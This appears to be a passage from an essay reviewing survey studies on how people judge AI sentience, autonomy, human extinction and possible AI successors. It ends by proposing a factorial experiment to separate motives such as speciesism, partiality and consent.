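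There is also an explanation that doesn't involve bias. A company that built robots to die in mines would have good reason not to make them understand what was happening, so participants may have guessed that it hadn't. If the bias is real, it could grow. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, expects developers, politicians and consumers to have an incentive to deny that AIs are sentient if admitting it would be expensive. That motive is convenience rather than loyalty to humans, so it would lead people to ignore the claims of the AIs they use but give them little reason to care who inherits the world.

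### Autonomy and sentience

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, in which an AI was described as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Sentience did more to increase people's moral consideration for AIs, while autonomy did more to make AIs seem threatening. Autonomy had no effect on support for regulating AI, and sentience had an inconsistent effect.

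The two descriptions roughly match the two meanings of succession. People who fear AIs taking control should respond mainly to autonomy, and learning that the AIs are happy may not reassure them. People who doubt that AIs could replace humans as moral patients should respond to sentience. However, participants inferred autonomy from sentience more than the reverse. So if a survey describes successors as conscious without specifying their power, some respondents may object to power they assume the successors have.

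These experiments included no humans for comparison, so they don't measure bias toward humans. Participants might have found an unaccountable group of people with the same autonomy just as threatening.

### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

If people prize the human species as such, they should think that losing its last members is much worse than losing the same number of people from a species that survives. The philosopher Derek Parfit predicted that most people would not think this. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction in a project with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes:

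- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who put A first and C last, usually more than 80 per cent, then said whether the difference between A and B or between B and C was greater. People who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad". The researchers gave other groups altered versions of the story.

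| Version | Uniquely bad, Britain | Uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| If humanity survives, its future is long and far better than today | 77% | 67% |

All the increases over the original version were statistically significant except the American one for sterility.

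Parfit was right about most people, but the result is weaker evidence of indifference to the species than it looks. Let N be the world's population, d the badness of one death, and E whatever is bad about extinction besides the deaths. Going from A to B costs 0.8 × N × d. Going from B to C costs 0.2 × N × d + E. The second step is worse only if

E > 0.6 × N × d.

With eight billion people, participants would count as finding extinction uniquely bad only if they thought the end of humanity, apart from the individual deaths, was worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it was as bad as four billion deaths would value the species very highly, but would still be among the 77 per cent of British participants who did not find extinction uniquely bad.

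The zebra version fits this reading. Schubert and colleagues think people feel less strongly about individual zebras, so the deaths no longer dominate the comparison. Many participants in this version thought losing the last zebras was the greater loss, and loyalty to their own kind can't explain that. They may see value in any species that exists, much as Cohen would.

The sterility version is closest to a succession in which nobody dies early. Complete sterility would end humanity, but 53 per cent of the British participants and 71 per cent of the Americans did not find it uniquely bad. If people were strongly attached to the species, most should have. However, these participants may have been thinking of the misery of people who wanted children, or may not have noticed that humanity would die out, because the description never mentioned extinction.

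The reminder had a large effect, although people could have worked out most of its content for themselves. In a blog post about the study, Schubert (2019) infers that ordinary people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most have not thought much about it. Answers to a poll on human replacement could depend just as much on its wording.

Describing a wonderful future had the largest effect. Someone who valued only the survival of the species would have equal reason to save it whether its future was mediocre or wonderful. Many participants must therefore also care about how well people live. But this version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and some participants may have been responding to that.

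The researchers also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the follow-up question about the original version, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad. They may have assumed that the future would be very good without being told so. Barnett suspected that some people in these circles had a hidden attachment to the human species, which would lead to the same answer.

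### What people say would be lost

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample, each of 143 to 251 people, whether human extinction in the next hundred years would be good or bad. Between 66 and 70 per cent said it would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were that all human progress would be lost, that humanity would have failed in its duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer.

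AI successors could preserve much of human progress, and nobody has to suffer if the last humans die of old age. The duty to future generations is harder to interpret, because it might be a duty to whoever comes next or it might require that there be future human generations.

Most participants had imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. They thought extinction was worse if it was painful, but on average they still considered a painless extinction bad, so suffering is only part of their objection.

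It is less clear how much people would give up to prevent extinction. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction risk on its own, 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample ranked it sixth out of eight priorities, behind homelessness and law and order but ahead of transport and car crashes.

In both studies, humanity went extinct without a successor. Human lives, human culture and the species all ended together, so a participant who cared about only one of them would still have seen extinction as a loss.

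### An experiment on successors

A better experiment would add successors to the sterility version. Everyone now alive would live a full life, no more human children would be born on Earth, and a new population would inherit the planet. The experimenter would vary four things:

- Kind: the successors are AIs, biological aliens, or humans from a distant colony that lost contact with Earth long ago. All of them arrive from space in the same way, so that participants don't distrust the AIs because of the company that made them.
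- Values: they love friendship, art and fairness, or they care only about something harmless and pointless.
- Consciousness: they have rich experiences, or none.
- Consent: everyone on Earth freely chose to have no children, or a small group secretly made everyone infertile.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. Participants would struggle to imagine a whole colony of humans without consciousness, so the experiment should omit those four versions, leaving twenty. Each participant would read one version and say whether that future was better or worse than one in which people on Earth went on having children. Half would give their own view, and the other half, as in *Humans first*, would say how a fair-minded alien with no tie to either side should answer.

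| Motive | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Strict speciesism | Human successors score higher than equally good aliens and AIs, even when the outside alien is judging. |
| Partiality | Human successors score higher when participants answer for themselves, but not when the outside alien is judging. |
| Attachment to what exists | All successors score well below the present population's own descendants, including the humans from the colony. |
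| Particular values | Successors that love friendship and art score higher, whatever kind they are. |
| Rights and consent | Scores rise when everyone agreed, by about as much for human successors as for the others. |
| Expected welfare | Conscious successors score higher, and AIs do as well as aliens among people who believe that both are conscious. |

If AIs scored lower than aliens with the same description, the likely cause would be an aversion to machines or doubt that machines could feel. To separate these, the experimenter should ask each participant how likely it is that such successors would have experiences. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* shows why describing them as humanlike is not enough. The experimenter should report the results both with and without the doubters, because excluding them would remove more people from the AI groups and leave participants there who were unusually friendly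 to machines.

The result for partiality could also be misread. Someone like Panickssery, who wants an unbroken line of descent, might feel no closer to the colonists than to the aliens, and so appear to be attached to what exists. A follow-up question about colonists who had left Earth only a generation ago would help distinguish the two motives.

With 2,400 participants, each version would get 120 answers. Among people answering for themselves, the experiment could reliably detect a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between conscious human and conscious AI successors. When the outside alien was judging, that gap would have to change by just over a third of a standard deviation for the experiment to detect the change. Changing the rescuer's species in *Humans first* moved answers about the human and the Bredlan by 0.59, so the experiment should detect an effect of similar size.

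People may give the lowest possible score to every version in which a small group made everyone infertile. Nothing else in those versions could then lower the score further, so the experimenter couldn't use them to measure the other motives. The experimenter should therefore assign extra participants to the three versions in which the successors are conscious, share human values and have everyone's consent, because those versions differ only in whether the successors are humans, aliens or AIs.
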